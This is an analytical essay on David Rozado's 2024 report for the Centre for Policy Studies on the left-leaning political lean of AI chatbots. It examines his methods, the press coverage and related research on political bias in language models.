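# David Rozado's 2024 Centre for Policy Studies report on left-leaning policy advice from AI chatbots

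## The report and its reception in Britain

*The Politics of AI*, by David Rozado, is a report on the political leanings of large language models, the AI systems that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right think tank in London, published it on 28 October 2024. Rozado asked 24 models for policy recommendations for the United Kingdom and the European Union, and more than 80% of the recommendations leaned left. He also asked about political leaders, parties and ideologies, and the models generally described the left more positively than the right. According to the published summary, 23 of the 24 models showed a left-leaning bias in almost every category of question, and the exception was a model designed to be right of centre.

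Keith Joseph and Margaret Thatcher founded the Centre for Policy Studies in 1974. It argues for free markets, low taxes and a small state, and has historical links to the Conservative Party, so it had an obvious interest in a finding that chatbots lean left. But the tests were the work of Rozado, an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in Dunedin, New Zealand. He had published a paper on the political biases of ChatGPT in March 2023, a few months after the chatbot came out. He has since applied the same approach to the United States in a study for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, again scoring policy recommendations and the tone of what models write about public figures.

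### The kinds of model

Rozado's own summary of the new study, *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, sorts the models by how much training they have had. A base model has had only the first stage, in which its developers train it on a vast body of internet text to predict the next piece of text. It follows instructions badly. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since a web page could plausibly do either. Companies do not normally deploy base models for public use.

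A conversational model, such as those used in ChatGPT or Gemini, is a base model with further training in how to answer people. Developers train it on examples of instructions with good responses. Many then add reinforcement learning, which uses ratings from humans or another AI system to train the model to give the kind of answer the raters prefer.

Rozado built the remaining two conversational models himself, for comparison, by fine-tuning (training further on selected examples) with politically slanted text. He called them Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) describes how he made models of these names from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. He trained the left-wing one on text from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* and book excerpts by writers including Joseph Stiglitz, and the right-wing one on text from *National Review*, *The American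 Conservative* and authors such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell. He also used GPT-3.5 to generate artificial examples with the desired slant. Around 30,000 snippets of text were enough to move each model to its intended side.

It is unclear whether these two models are among the 24. The published summary implies that at least one is, because its single exception is a model built to lean right, and Rozado also divides "the 24" into all three kinds. But he counts 14,400 policy recommendations from 24 models and another 1,200 from the two experimental ones, which makes 26 models. If both experimental models are included in the "23 of 24" figure, one of the 23 leaned left because Rozado had trained it to. If neither is, the right-wing exception is not one of the 24.

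### Why Rozado designed a new study

*The political preferences of LLMs* appeared in PLOS ONE on 31 July 2024, three months before the think tank's report. Rozado gave 24 conversational models 11 political orientation tests, questionnaires such as the Political Compass that place people on a political map according to the statements they accept or reject. Each model took each test ten times, for a total of 2,640 tests. A script sent each question in a fresh conversation, with the permitted answers and usually a line urging the model to choose one. GPT-3.5 then matched the reply to a permitted answer. If none matched, the script sent the question again, up to ten times.

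Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. On the Political Compass, whose two scales run from -10 to +10, the models averaged -3.69 on economic questions and -4.19 on social ones, both on the side that Rozado counts as left. The British edition of the iSideWith quiz matched the models more closely with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives or the Democratic Unionists. The Nolan Test was the exception. It classed most models as centrists, and Rozado had no explanation for this. Five base models also scored near the centre, but so do random answers, and the base models' replies were so often incoherent that Rozado called these results inconclusive.

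Such tests are flawed because they make chatbots choose from a list of answers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, had described the problem a year earlier in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They were criticising a 2023 study from the University of East Anglia, which had reported that ChatGPT favoured the Democrats in the US, Labour in the UK and President Lula in Brazil. Narayanan and Kapoor put the study's 62 questions to ChatGPT directly. GPT-4, the stronger of the two models then behind the chatbot, declined to give an opinion on 52, and GPT-3.5 declined on 33. When they made the models choose from a list, both gave a direct response about 80% of the time. They argued that people do not talk to chatbots in multiple choice, so what matters is whether a chatbot nudges its users in open-ended conversation.

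They also complained that the East Anglia researchers had tested an older model that ChatGPT did not use and had put dozens of questions into a single prompt. A critic named Colin Fraser found that the result depended on whether the prompt mentioned the average Democrat or the average Republican first. These objections do not apply to Rozado, who used many models and asked each question separately. The objection about forced answers does apply to his PLOS ONE paper. In that study, GPT-4 gave an unusable reply 33% of the time, mostly by saying that it had no political preferences, and the script asked again. Someone who asked only once would often have received no opinion.

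Paul Röttger and colleagues had argued in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that political orientation tests are not valid for language models, both because the answers vary and because the format is artificial. Rozado did not accept the first criticism, since a model's scores typically varied by only about 8% between retakes, even though the wording around the questions kept changing. He called the second "more valid" and recommended that future studies look at long, open-ended answers instead.

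A small experiment from the following year suggests that he was right on both counts. In Cripps' *LLMs are Left-Leaning Liberals* (2025), lawyers at the British firm Cripps gave several chatbots the start of a sentence and four ways to finish it. With a neutral ending on offer, the chatbots tended to take it; once the lawyers removed it, almost all of them picked left-leaning endings. So a forced choice can manufacture a partisan where there was a fence-sitter. But the chatbots' free-text answers on subjects such as abortion and immigration broadly leaned the same way, so the format does not seem to be the source of the direction. (The lawyers did ask outright for the chatbots' views, which few users do.)

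In *The Politics of AI*, Rozado carried out the kind of study he had recommended, asking the models open questions, letting them answer at length and scoring what they wrote. He asked about European policy because most earlier work had covered American issues such as gun control and the death penalty, which are a poor guide to how a model handles British housing or EU farm policy. The published summary calls the report the first of its kind with a UK and EU focus. That is fair if "of its kind" means using open-ended questions, though the East Anglia team had already drawn conclusions about Labour, and Rozado's PLOS ONE paper had included a British quiz.

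The new design addresses only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. They wanted evidence from real use, but Rozado still wrote the prompts himself, from templates. Very few people ask ChatGPT how the EU should reform its policy on a given topic. As AI Snake Oil pointed out, outside researchers had no access to what people do ask. The AI companies were more responsible for this than the researchers who studied their products.

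### Press, campaigners and government

The Centre for Policy Studies' press release, *Left-leaning bias 'commonplace' in AI powered chatbots, shows new report* (2024), opened with the concern that a chatbot gives what may look like the definitive answer, whereas a traditional search engine offers a range of results. The *Telegraph* and a local radio site, Net FM (2024), covered the report.

The Free Speech Union, a campaign group that monitors ideological bias in AI, published the fullest British account. In *'Woke' chatbots discriminate against free speech, according to new study*, Frederick Attenborough (2024) credited the *Telegraph* and got most of the numbers right. He also wrote that the models were more negative about right-wing "ideologies and politicians" than about left-wing ones. This is a fair account of the findings on ideologies, but the claim about politicians rests on the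 weakest result in the report. The average tone was positive towards leaders of both camps, at +0.48 for the left and +0.36 for the right on a scale from -1 to +1. Rozado called the difference "very mild" and found no consistent pattern across countries.

After describing the policy recommendations, Attenborough also wrote that "this tendency" held across Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the UK, but Rozado had asked for recommendations only for the EU and the UK. Rozado's country-by-country remark concerned the tone towards political parties. Attenborough also reported a warning about "factual accuracy", but the tests scored political lean and tone, neither of which shows whether an answer is true. The charge in his title, that chatbots discriminate against free speech, rests on a list of the terms that conversational models used most often when they wrote about civil rights. The list included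 "hate speech" but not "free speech". That difference of emphasis is telling, but a phrase can appear in many answers without making such a list.

A week later, Ian Silvera (2024) wrote about the report in *How does your AI assistant vote?* for SEC Newgate, a communications and public affairs consultancy. He told his readers that the think tank was right-leaning, which Attenborough had not done. His examples on housing, civil rights and energy follow Attenborough's almost word for word, which suggests that both used the same press material. Silvera added that the findings mattered because governments were starting to use these systems. The British government was about to test GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for its website, with up to 15,000 business users.

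GOV.UK Chat was a weak example of this worry, though the worry is reasonable in general. The trial version drew on 30 official pages about matters such as tax, trade marks and setting up a company, which is very different from asking a model what housing policy should be. The government's published figures on the chatbot covered usefulness and accuracy, not political bias. In an earlier test, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and 80% of the answers were accurate, according to Lord Vallance's reply for the science department in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a page on a website that reprints parliamentary questions. A year later, the chatbot was running on models from the American company Anthropic, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025).

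Attenborough and Silvera both also cited a study by researchers at Ghent University and the Public University of Navarre, who had concluded that a model's ideological stance often reflects "the worldview of its creators". Silvera presented it as complementary to Rozado's. The comparison is a little awkward because those researchers found that models differ from one another, and from one language to the next, while Rozado's results are striking for how alike the models are. Citing the study also raises the question of motive, and a reader who had seen only the headlines could easily have concluded that Silicon Valley was making chatbots lean left on purpose.

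Rozado had cautioned in his PLOS ONE paper that his earlier results were not evidence that AI companies deliberately inject political preferences into their models. He suggested that the instructions given to the people who rate answers during training, or the culture those people work in, could tilt a model without anyone intending it. Developers may also have trained newer models on text from ChatGPT, which already leaned left, although he doubted that this could account for every model he tested.

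No AI company or minister seems to have replied to the report, and no one seems to have published a detailed rebuttal. The British coverage largely repeated the report's claims. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same complaint in 2023 about coverage of the East Anglia study, after finding that neither the *Washington Post* nor *Forbes* had asked an independent researcher about it.

The most pointed criticism of Rozado's report is a reader's comment beneath his own summary. The reader agreed that the models are biased but suggested that the main cause is the request for policy recommendations. People on the left tell governments what to do more often than people on the right, some of whom want governments to do less. Text that begins by recommending that EU leaders take some step therefore tends to come from charities, academics and newspaper columnists, and a model trained on such text will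 reproduce its politics. Rightwing GPT's answers to the same prompts focused on markets, competition and new construction, so the request does not dictate the answer, but that model had special training. The reader's explanation remains plausible for ordinary chatbots, and if it is correct, part of the 80% figure reflects the kind of document Rozado asked for. It explains less well why the models also described left-wing parties more warmly, since those prompts did not ask for recommendations.

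Later British discussion has made little use of the report. When lawyers at Cripps discussed the subject in May 2025, they cited Rozado's PLOS ONE paper, which used forced-choice questions. They asked the government, or a body such as the Alan Turing Institute, to back a simple visual score showing users how far a model leans. They also wanted regulators to have the power to audit models for bias. In December 2025 an MP asked about a law against "designed in bias" in chatbots, a phrase that implies intent, which Rozado had declined to infer. The junior minister Kanishka Narayan answered that data protection, equality and sector-specific rules already apply to AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

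## How the models' policy advice was tested

Rozado combined 20 policy areas with a set of prompt templates, which are fixed requests with a blank for the topic. Attenborough quoted one as "Discuss ways in which the EU could refine its policies concerning {topic}." A model could answer such a prompt at length and in its own words. Rozado then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each answer left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.

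Rozado collected 30 recommendations on each topic from each model, or 600 per model. The 24 models gave 14,400 recommendations for the EU, and he then repeated the exercise for the UK. Four days before the report came out, he put the answers and templates in a public archive as *Dataset for "The Politics of AI"* (Rozado, 2024), so anyone can read the answers and relabel them.

The sample is large, but thirty answers about housing from one model mainly show how that model responds to Rozado's housing prompts. They are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a different kind of question. Rozado did introduce some variety, at least in the American follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025). He drew the 30 prompts for each topic at random from his list and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.

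### The policy score

In the American study, Rozado scored each left-leaning answer as -1, each centrist one as 0 and each right-leaning one as +1, then averaged them to get the policy score. The appendix calls these values negative, neutral and positive, which is the wording of his separate test of tone, but he clearly means left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. He cites the European report as the precedent for this part of the study, so he presumably used the same rule there.

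If a model gives 30 answers on housing, and the judge labels 25 of them left-leaning, 4 centrist and 1 right-leaning, its policy score is (-25 + 0 + 1) / 30 = -0.8. A model with 24 left-leaning answers and 6 centrist ones would also score -0.8, as would a model with 27 left-leaning answers and 3 right-leaning ones. A model that sometimes gives right-leaning advice can therefore have the same score as one that never does.

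The report's headline figure is a share of answers, so it can correspond to different scores. If exactly 80% of answers lean left, the score is -0.8 when the rest are centrist and -0.6 when the rest all lean right. Rozado described the British answers as predominantly "centrist or left-leaning", which suggests that the UK answers that didn't lean left were mostly centrist.

Neither number measures how far left the advice was. A proposal to raise the minimum wage by 20 pence and a proposal to nationalise every rented home both count as -1. A chatbot that gave only cautious centre-left advice would therefore score -1, the most left-wing score possible, and a chatbot whose advice was 80% left-wing would not necessarily be radical.

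Rozado's three labels don't measure how one-sided or how radical a piece of advice is. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), a test of what models write about 212 political issues, measures one-sidedness, though not radicalism, on a finer, five-step scale. It separates texts that give only one side from texts that mostly give one side but mention the other. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts, it was consistently for or against something on 111 issues, and on 75 of those its usual answer also mentioned the other side.

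Political lean can also be tested by measuring a model's distance from real parties, which can make the lean look much smaller. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models with eight Swedish parties on 97 policy propositions, using a scale from -2 (completely disagree) to +2 (completely agree). All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but by small margins. Anthropic's Claude was on average 1.48 points from the Social Democrats, 1.60 from the centre-right Moderates and 1.72 from both the Left Party and the nationalist Sweden Democrats. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. These are newer models writing about another country, so the result does not show that the 2024 models leaned only slightly, but it does show that models can all lean the same way while being nearly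 as close to other parties.

### What the models recommended

More than 80% of the models' recommendations for the EU leaned left, as did more than 80% of those for the UK. As examples, Rozado cited proposals for public housing, rent control, a higher minimum wage and progressive taxation in the EU, and for higher taxes, mandatory diversity training and quotas for under-represented groups in the UK. He called these legitimate views held mostly by people left of centre.

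The two examples that Attenborough quoted in full were about immigration. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, suggested that the EU create "more legal channels for immigration", such as work, student and family visas. Zephyr, from the company Hugging Face, proposed that Britain give undocumented immigrants access to healthcare, education and jobs, as well as "a pathway to citizenship".

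That last phrase comes from American politics, so a model asked about Britain may be repeating an argument from another country. Political labels can also differ between countries. Support for a higher minimum wage is a fairly reliable sign of left-wing politics in Washington, but in Britain a Conservative chancellor, George Osborne, introduced the National Living Wage in 2016. Employers' groups also ask for more work visas. Diversity quotas therefore support the finding much more clearly than visas do. Rozado selected these examples from thousands of answers, so they illustrate the 80% figure but don't add to the evidence for it.

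The base models, which have had no training in how to answer users, scored nearer the centre but still mildly left. Base models often reply with incoherent text, and text with no clear politics tends to pull an average towards zero whatever political lean the model has absorbed, so the result does not necessarily show that later training pushes models leftwards. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) also found a weak signal, with one base model showing no statistically significant stance on four of eight policy issues, although the direction of the stances was mostly similar to that of fully trained models. In his American study, Rozado accepted that the later training might be perfectly neutral and merely make an existing lean easier to measure.

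Base models are built to continue text, so a reader of Rozado's summary suggested testing them by giving them the start of a sentence, such as "In conclusion, political leaders should", and seeing how they finish it. This would reduce incoherent responses, though the choice of opening words could introduce its own slant.

The result also depends on the choice of topics, because an average over 20 topics gives cultural heritage as much weight as housing, and the lean varied by topic. Attenborough reported that it was particularly strong on housing, immigration, the environment and civil rights. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* singled out law and order as an issue on which almost none of the models had a strong stance. A list with more questions about crime and fewer about the environment might well have produced a figure below 80%. It would probably not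 have reversed the result. If a quarter of the topics split evenly between left and right and the rest stayed at 80%, a clear majority would still be on the left.

### How many models leaned left

It is unclear whether the 24 models include Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT, but every ordinary model leaned left either way. There are 22 ordinary models if both are included, 23 if only Rightwing GPT is, and 24 if neither is. The "23 of the 24" in the published summary is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that one chatbot on the market did not lean left.

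More seriously, the count treats a slight lean and a heavy one alike. The 23 presumably include the base models, which were only mildly left of centre. The models are also not independent of one another. In the American study, where Rozado lists them, 15 of the 20 conversational models came from four companies (Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic). Five of those 15 were versions of Meta's Llama, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among models from five different companies would be. Still, the other models on that list, from xAI, Mistral, Hugging Face and Nous Research, also leaned left.

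### The word counts

To illustrate the lean, Rozado compared the most frequent terms in the EU recommendations with those Rightwing GPT used. On housing, the conversational models often used "social housing" and "rent control", while Rightwing GPT used "developers", "construction", "supply" and "new housing". On energy, the conversational models' list included "renewable energy", "energy efficiency" and "greenhouse gas", but not "nuclear energy", which Rightwing GPT used. The list's only term related to energy independence was "energy security". On civil rights, Rightwing GPT emphasised "freedom", while the others used "hate speech". The conversational models also mentioned "climate change" in their advice on agriculture, international relations and cultural heritage.

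These lists illustrate the finding vividly, but they are weak evidence of bias. Counting terms doesn't distinguish an answer that recommends rent control from one that warns against it. Rightwing GPT is also an odd baseline, because even a neutral model would look left-wing next to it. The comparison makes some ideas seem more right-wing than they are. "Construction" and "new housing", for example, are hardly distinctive of British conservatives, since Labour won the 2024 election on a promise to build 1.5 million homes.

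The best defence of Rozado is that his 80% figure does not depend on the comparison with Rightwing GPT. The figure comes from the judge's labels, which do not involve that model, and he offered Rightwing GPT's terms as a contrast.

For the American study, Rozado went through speeches in the US Congress from 2010 to 2022 and picked out 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 that Republicans used much more, such as "illegal immigrants" and "government spending". He then measured how far each model's use of these phrases was from each party's. His measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the phrases appear in the same proportions in two bodies of text and rises as the proportions differ more. Each model's score is its distance from the Democrats minus its distance from the Republicans, so a negative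 score means that its use of the phrases was closer to the Democrats'.

Every conversational model used Democratic phrases more than Republican ones. In a check of the method, its results for a million articles from 48 news outlets had a correlation of 0.80 with the ratings of AllSides, a company that classifies media by political leaning. But zero on this scale may not be neutral. Rightwing GPT, despite its special training, used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. Rozado suggested that Democrats' favourite phrases may be more common in everyday English, in which case ordinary writing would score slightly Democratic. The Congress test therefore supports the direction of the European result much better than it supports any estimate of its size.

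*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with European politicians using real votes in parliament, which cover a much wider range of decisions than a hand-picked questionnaire. It reported the same left-liberal tendency seen in questionnaires.

### Whether the question invited the answer

The harder objection is that asking a model to "refine" a policy assumes that the policy should exist, so the natural reply is a list of things for government to do. Someone who thinks the EU should have no housing policy has little to say in response. The problem is worse for the EU, which has modest powers to tax and spend and acts largely through regulation, so advice to it tends to be advice to regulate. Rozado's results are evidence against this EU-specific part of the objection, because the lean was about the same for the UK, whose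 government can cut taxes, privatise and deregulate as it likes.

Immigration is a better test of the general objection that the prompts simply drew out calls for more government action. It was among the topics on which the models leaned left most clearly. If the objection were correct, those answers should have leaned right, since it is mostly the right that wants more border guards, checks and deportations. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports a similar pattern. The models it tested favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection but opposed a restrictive migration policy, a combination that a preference for state action alone does not explain.

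This test doesn't rebut the point that Rozado's reader made about who writes policy recommendations, because charities, academics and columnists tend to lean left on immigration too. Asking a model for other kinds of writing would show whether it shares their politics only when it writes policy recommendations.

Röttger and colleagues drew 3,916 templates from people's real requests for chatbots to write essays, stories, poems and other texts, and removed any wording that suggested a point of view. They then combined 1,000 of these templates with each issue. All eight models still had a usual stance on at least 70% of the issues, although that stance was often neutral. On the 20 issues for which the researchers compared the models with American voters, every model was much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The models therefore lean left even when they are not asked for policy recommendations,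 at least when measured against American opinion.

Two economics studies tested models without asking for advice. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) had a model rate policies such as a fiscal stimulus or a change in taxation while varying their predicted effects. Unemployment, inequality, financial stability and environmental harm affected the ratings more than growth, inflation or government debt did. The title slightly overstates this result, since bankers also worry about financial stability. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) provides stronger evidence because its questions about cause and effect had correct answers. Models were more often right when the correct answer favoured government intervention than when it favoured the market. The gap was 20.2 percentage points in healthcare and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 in trade.

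Rozado's wording probably did not create the lean, but it may have increased it. None of these studies used his templates, so they cannot show how much of the 80% comes from the word "refine". A simple test would be to ask the same models a different question about the same 20 topics, such as which policies the EU should scrap, and see how far the figure falls.

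## How the models described leaders, parties and ideologies

Rozado also had the models describe politicians, parties and ideologies. GPT-4o-mini again labelled the answers, this time as negative (-1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). The sentiment score is the average of these labels.

The leaders were presidents, prime ministers and chancellors who won national elections in Europe's 15 most populous countries and held office between 2000 and 2022. The parties were the six with the most votes in each country's latest national election. Rozado sorted both groups into left and right using Wikipedia's labels. For mainstream ideologies, he used terms such as "progressivism" and "social liberalism" for the left and "traditionalism" and "social conservatism" for the right. He also prompted the models about the "far left", the "hard left" and their right-wing counterparts.

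The table gives the conversational models' average scores. The sentiment gap is the left's score minus the right's.

| Subject | Left | Right | Sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders | +0.48 | +0.36 | 0.12 |
| Parties | +0.71 | +0.15 | 0.56 |
| Mainstream ideologies | +0.79 | +0.24 | 0.55 |
| Extreme ideologies | +0.06 | -0.77 | 0.83 |

On average, the models described right-wing leaders, parties and mainstream ideologies in mildly positive terms, and only the far right in clearly negative terms. But they described left-wing parties and ideologies much more positively, and the gap between left-wing and right-wing parties appeared in each of the five largest countries.

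The result for leaders is much weaker and shows no consistent pattern across countries. A reader of Rozado's summary noticed that the models seemed to dislike Hungary's Viktor Orbán, while the result for Romania pointed in the opposite direction. Each country's score also depends on very few leaders. Germany had only three chancellors in those years, and Angela Merkel was the only one from the right, so the German comparison largely measures how the models write about her.

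Rozado found a "stark asymmetry" when he repeated the test for the United States with 290 public figures, including senators, governors, judges and journalists. He used 15 prompts for each figure from a list of neutral templates, such as "Tell me the most important facts to know about" followed by the name. He described the result as similar to the European one, but that comparison is questionable because the European difference was so small.

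A model that writes politely about every leader may still favour one side when it has to choose. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) ran several virtual elections with multiple models and reported that the models leaned left.

### Which right-wing parties

The gap for parties is more than four times the gap for leaders. One explanation is that the parties include the radical right, which rarely produced a head of government in those years. In Britain, Rozado's rule selects Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party, the Greens and Reform UK (or the Brexit Party, its earlier name, if he used the 2019 election). Only the Conservatives and Reform are on the right, so Reform counts for half of the right's British score. In Germany, the rule includes the right-wing AfD, but the socialist party Die Linke makes the top six only if the CDU and its Bavarian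 ally, the CSU, count as one party.

The gap can change considerably depending on which parties are included. Haman and Školník (2024), in *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?*, asked ChatGPT to rate the parties in the European Parliament every day for almost four weeks around the 2024 election. The scale ran from 0 (people should definitely not vote for the party) to 10 (they definitely should). The centre-left group averaged 6.75 and the centre-right group 6.16, a difference of about 0.6. Adding the Greens and the radical left to one side, and the two groups to the right of the centre-right to the other, roughly doubles the difference to 1.2.

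Most of that increase comes from Identity and Democracy, the radical-right group, which averaged only 2.78. ChatGPT also rated the radical left below the centre-right, at 5.33, but marked it down much less. Haman and Školník read ChatGPT's reasons and found that support for European integration was one of the strongest predictors of a high rating. Its apparent preference for the left may therefore partly reflect support for the EU.

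But radical parties can't explain everything. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* tested models on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. It attributed the same motions to different parties and measured how much this changed the share that each model supported. Support fell most consistently for right-wing parties, including mainstream ones such as the VVD in the Netherlands, Høyre in Norway and the People's Party in Spain. There were exceptions, such as a Mistral model whose support fell for nearly every Norwegian party.

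Rozado's result for mainstream ideologies suggests the same thing. That test involved no parties, yet the gap was almost as large as the one for parties.

It would help to split Rozado's right-wing parties into mainstream and radical ones and score them separately. The PopuList, a research project, already classifies European parties as populist, far right or far left. Such classifications can be imprecise, though. Pew Research Center (2025) classed Forza Italia as "strongly populist", the same as Lega and Brothers of Italy, because it used a different set of expert ratings, in which the experts had judged Italy's centre-right coalition as a whole.

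### Whether later training widened the gap

The base models had much smaller gaps of 0.13 for parties, 0.27 for mainstream ideologies and 0.28 for extreme ones. The training that turns a base model into a chatbot may at least double its political lean.

But the base models' incoherent answers could shrink these gaps, just as they could pull the policy scores toward neutral. If half of a model's answers about parties were gibberish that the judge labeled neutral, and the other half scored the same as a chatbot's, its gap would be 0.28 instead of 0.56, even though its political lean was the same.

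Rozado's own figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

| Subject | Base models | Conversational models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing parties | +0.09 | +0.71 | +0.62 |
| Right-wing parties | -0.04 | +0.15 | +0.19 |
| Left-wing ideologies | +0.21 | +0.79 | +0.58 |
| Right-wing ideologies | -0.06 | +0.24 | +0.30 |
| Far left | -0.18 | +0.06 | +0.24 |
| Far right | -0.46 | -0.77 | -0.31 |

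The base models were slightly negative about right-wing parties, right-wing ideologies and the far left, while the conversational models were slightly positive about all three. Added zeros can't explain this change, because they can move a score towards zero but not past it. My best reading of the table is that later training makes models nicer.

 

The conversational models described everything except the far right more positively than the base models did, and the difference was larger for the left. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of models. In the American study, for example, Rozado used 20 conversational models and six base models.

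Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared several chatbots with their own base versions. They collected 88,110 responses to political statements and excluded about a third, either because the answers were unrelated or because their classifier could not label them with at least 90% confidence. The models trained to follow instructions still leaned further left. Some of the difference may come from inconsistent answers by the base models, because a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite scores zero on their measure.

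The models' lean may also come from their training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* sampled the text used to train several open models. In the data for base models, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. In the later training data for one model, OLMo 3, the ratio was 6.3 to one among the example conversations and 4.5 to one in the data that taught it which answers people prefer. The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as the finished one, so later training seems to have strengthened an existing lean. But later training data was available for only this model family, and a correlation between data and answers doesn't prove that one caused the other.

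The effect of later training can also depend on the test. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research on social bias in which training on people's preferences reduced explicit bias but left implicit bias in place. If the same is true of political bias, chatbots may have learned to be tactful about named politicians without losing the underlying preference. That could partly explain why the gap for leaders is so small, though Rozado's test can't confirm it.

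### When a difference in tone is bias

The tone of a description does not show whether it is accurate, so a gap in tone is evidence of bias only if it is larger than the facts justify. Rozado did not check whether it was. King's College London's *media misuse of hard right label risks normalising extremist views* mentions, for example, that a former SS officer founded Austria's Freedom Party, and an honest history of that party will sound worse than an honest history of most others.

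Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the AI safety company Aligned AI, raised a similar problem in 2023 about the University of East Anglia's study of ChatGPT. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT*, he pointed out that many politicised questions have real answers, so ChatGPT might lean towards one side because that side is more often correct, or because ChatGPT is often wrong. Armstrong wanted researchers to compare ideology with accuracy before claiming bias. His point applies well to parties and leaders, which have records, but less well to ideologies, because there is no correct level of warmth for describing social conservatism.

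Accuracy and political lean may also be hard to separate. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, on datasets meant to teach truthfulness. The resulting models tended to lean left. Perhaps the datasets were slanted, or perhaps training a model to prefer true statements also leads it to favor some left-wing positions.

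Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, avoided much of this problem by keeping the sentence fixed and changing only the name. They took 450 sentences from European news, split equally among positive, neutral and negative portrayals of a politician. In one, a person "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians and asked seven models, in six languages, how each sentence portrayed the person. This gave them nearly 25 million results.

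A sentence should get the same label whether it names Olaf Scholz or Marine Le Pen. The researchers measured inconsistency using entropy, which is zero when a model gives the same label for every name and rises as the labels become more mixed. All 42 combinations of model and language showed some inconsistency. The models read sentences more favourably when the politician named was from the left, centre-left or centre than when the politician was from the right or far right. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and generally stronger in larger models.

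This answers several objections to Rozado's test. The politicians' records can't justify the difference, because the task was to judge the sentence. The researchers also divided the politicians into eight groups instead of two, so the far right could not drag down the score for the rest of the right. And when they replaced the real politicians with invented people of the same gender, age and nationality, most of the difference disappeared, which suggests that the models were reacting to the politicians' politics. (A little remained, partly because the models were slightly kinder to women's names.)

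The study may also help explain Rozado's weak result for leaders. The consistent penalty was for the right and far right, while the larger Llama and Qwen models were more positive towards the centre-right than their smaller versions. Most European heads of government come from the centre-left or centre-right, where you would expect a smaller gap. But Elbouanani and colleagues tested how models read about politicians, not how they describe politicians to a user, and did not test parties or ideologies.

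### "Far left" and "far right"

Rozado found the largest gap between how the models described the far right and the far left. He found it noteworthy that they were roughly neutral about the far left, since his prompts differed only in the word "right" or "left". But Kaufmann and Rozado reported in *The Media's 'Far-Right' Obsession* that most mainstream news outlets in their British and American sample mention the far right much more often than the far left. Models trained on news will therefore have seen the two phrases in different amounts and probably in different kinds of story.

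Journalists also use the labels loosely. According to King's College London, some outlets call extremist right-wing parties "hard-right" but often call left-wing groups "far-left". If "far left" often covers ordinary socialists as well as revolutionaries, a neutral tone towards it is less surprising.

Named people are a better test than labels because a name has a much clearer meaning. Elbouanani and colleagues list some of the politicians whose names drew the most negative readings. Adolf Hitler scored -0.81 and Joseph Stalin -0.34. Nick Griffin, the former leader of the British National Party, scored -0.36. Stalin's name is out of place in sentences from modern news, but neither vague labels nor the two men's records can explain why Griffin scored slightly worse than Stalin.

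## Whether the AI judge's verdict can be trusted

Almost every number in *The Politics of AI* depends on the labels GPT-4o-mini gave the models' answers. Labelling mistakes that consistently went in one direction would skew the results, whereas random ones would mostly add noise to them. Collecting more answers would not correct the skew, because the judge would make the same mistake on those too.

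### Where the judge puts the centre

"Centrist" means different things in different countries. In describing his American study, Rozado lists the three political labels but does not define them, so the judge's labels depended on whatever meanings it had learned in training. If those meanings were American, a lot of ordinary British policy would look left-wing, because it would sound Democratic in Washington. For example, keeping the NHS free at the point of use is close to a consensus in Britain, and Conservative governments banned most handguns in 1997 and wrote the 2050 net zero target into law in 2019.

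But the judge would have to mislabel a large share of the recommendations to cancel out the leftward lean. Suppose it labels 80 out of 100 recommendations left-leaning, and a British reader thinks the other 20 all lean right. That reader would have to move 60 of the 80 to the centre to balance the two sides. A smaller disagreement would reduce the lean but not remove it. If the reader moved only 20, the left-leaning share would fall from 80% to 60%.

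If the AI judge placed the political centre where Americans do, it should have rated advice for Britain and the EU as further left than advice for the United States. But Rozado described the American results as similar to the European ones, which suggests that either the judge's centre was not badly misplaced or the models gave much the same advice for all three.

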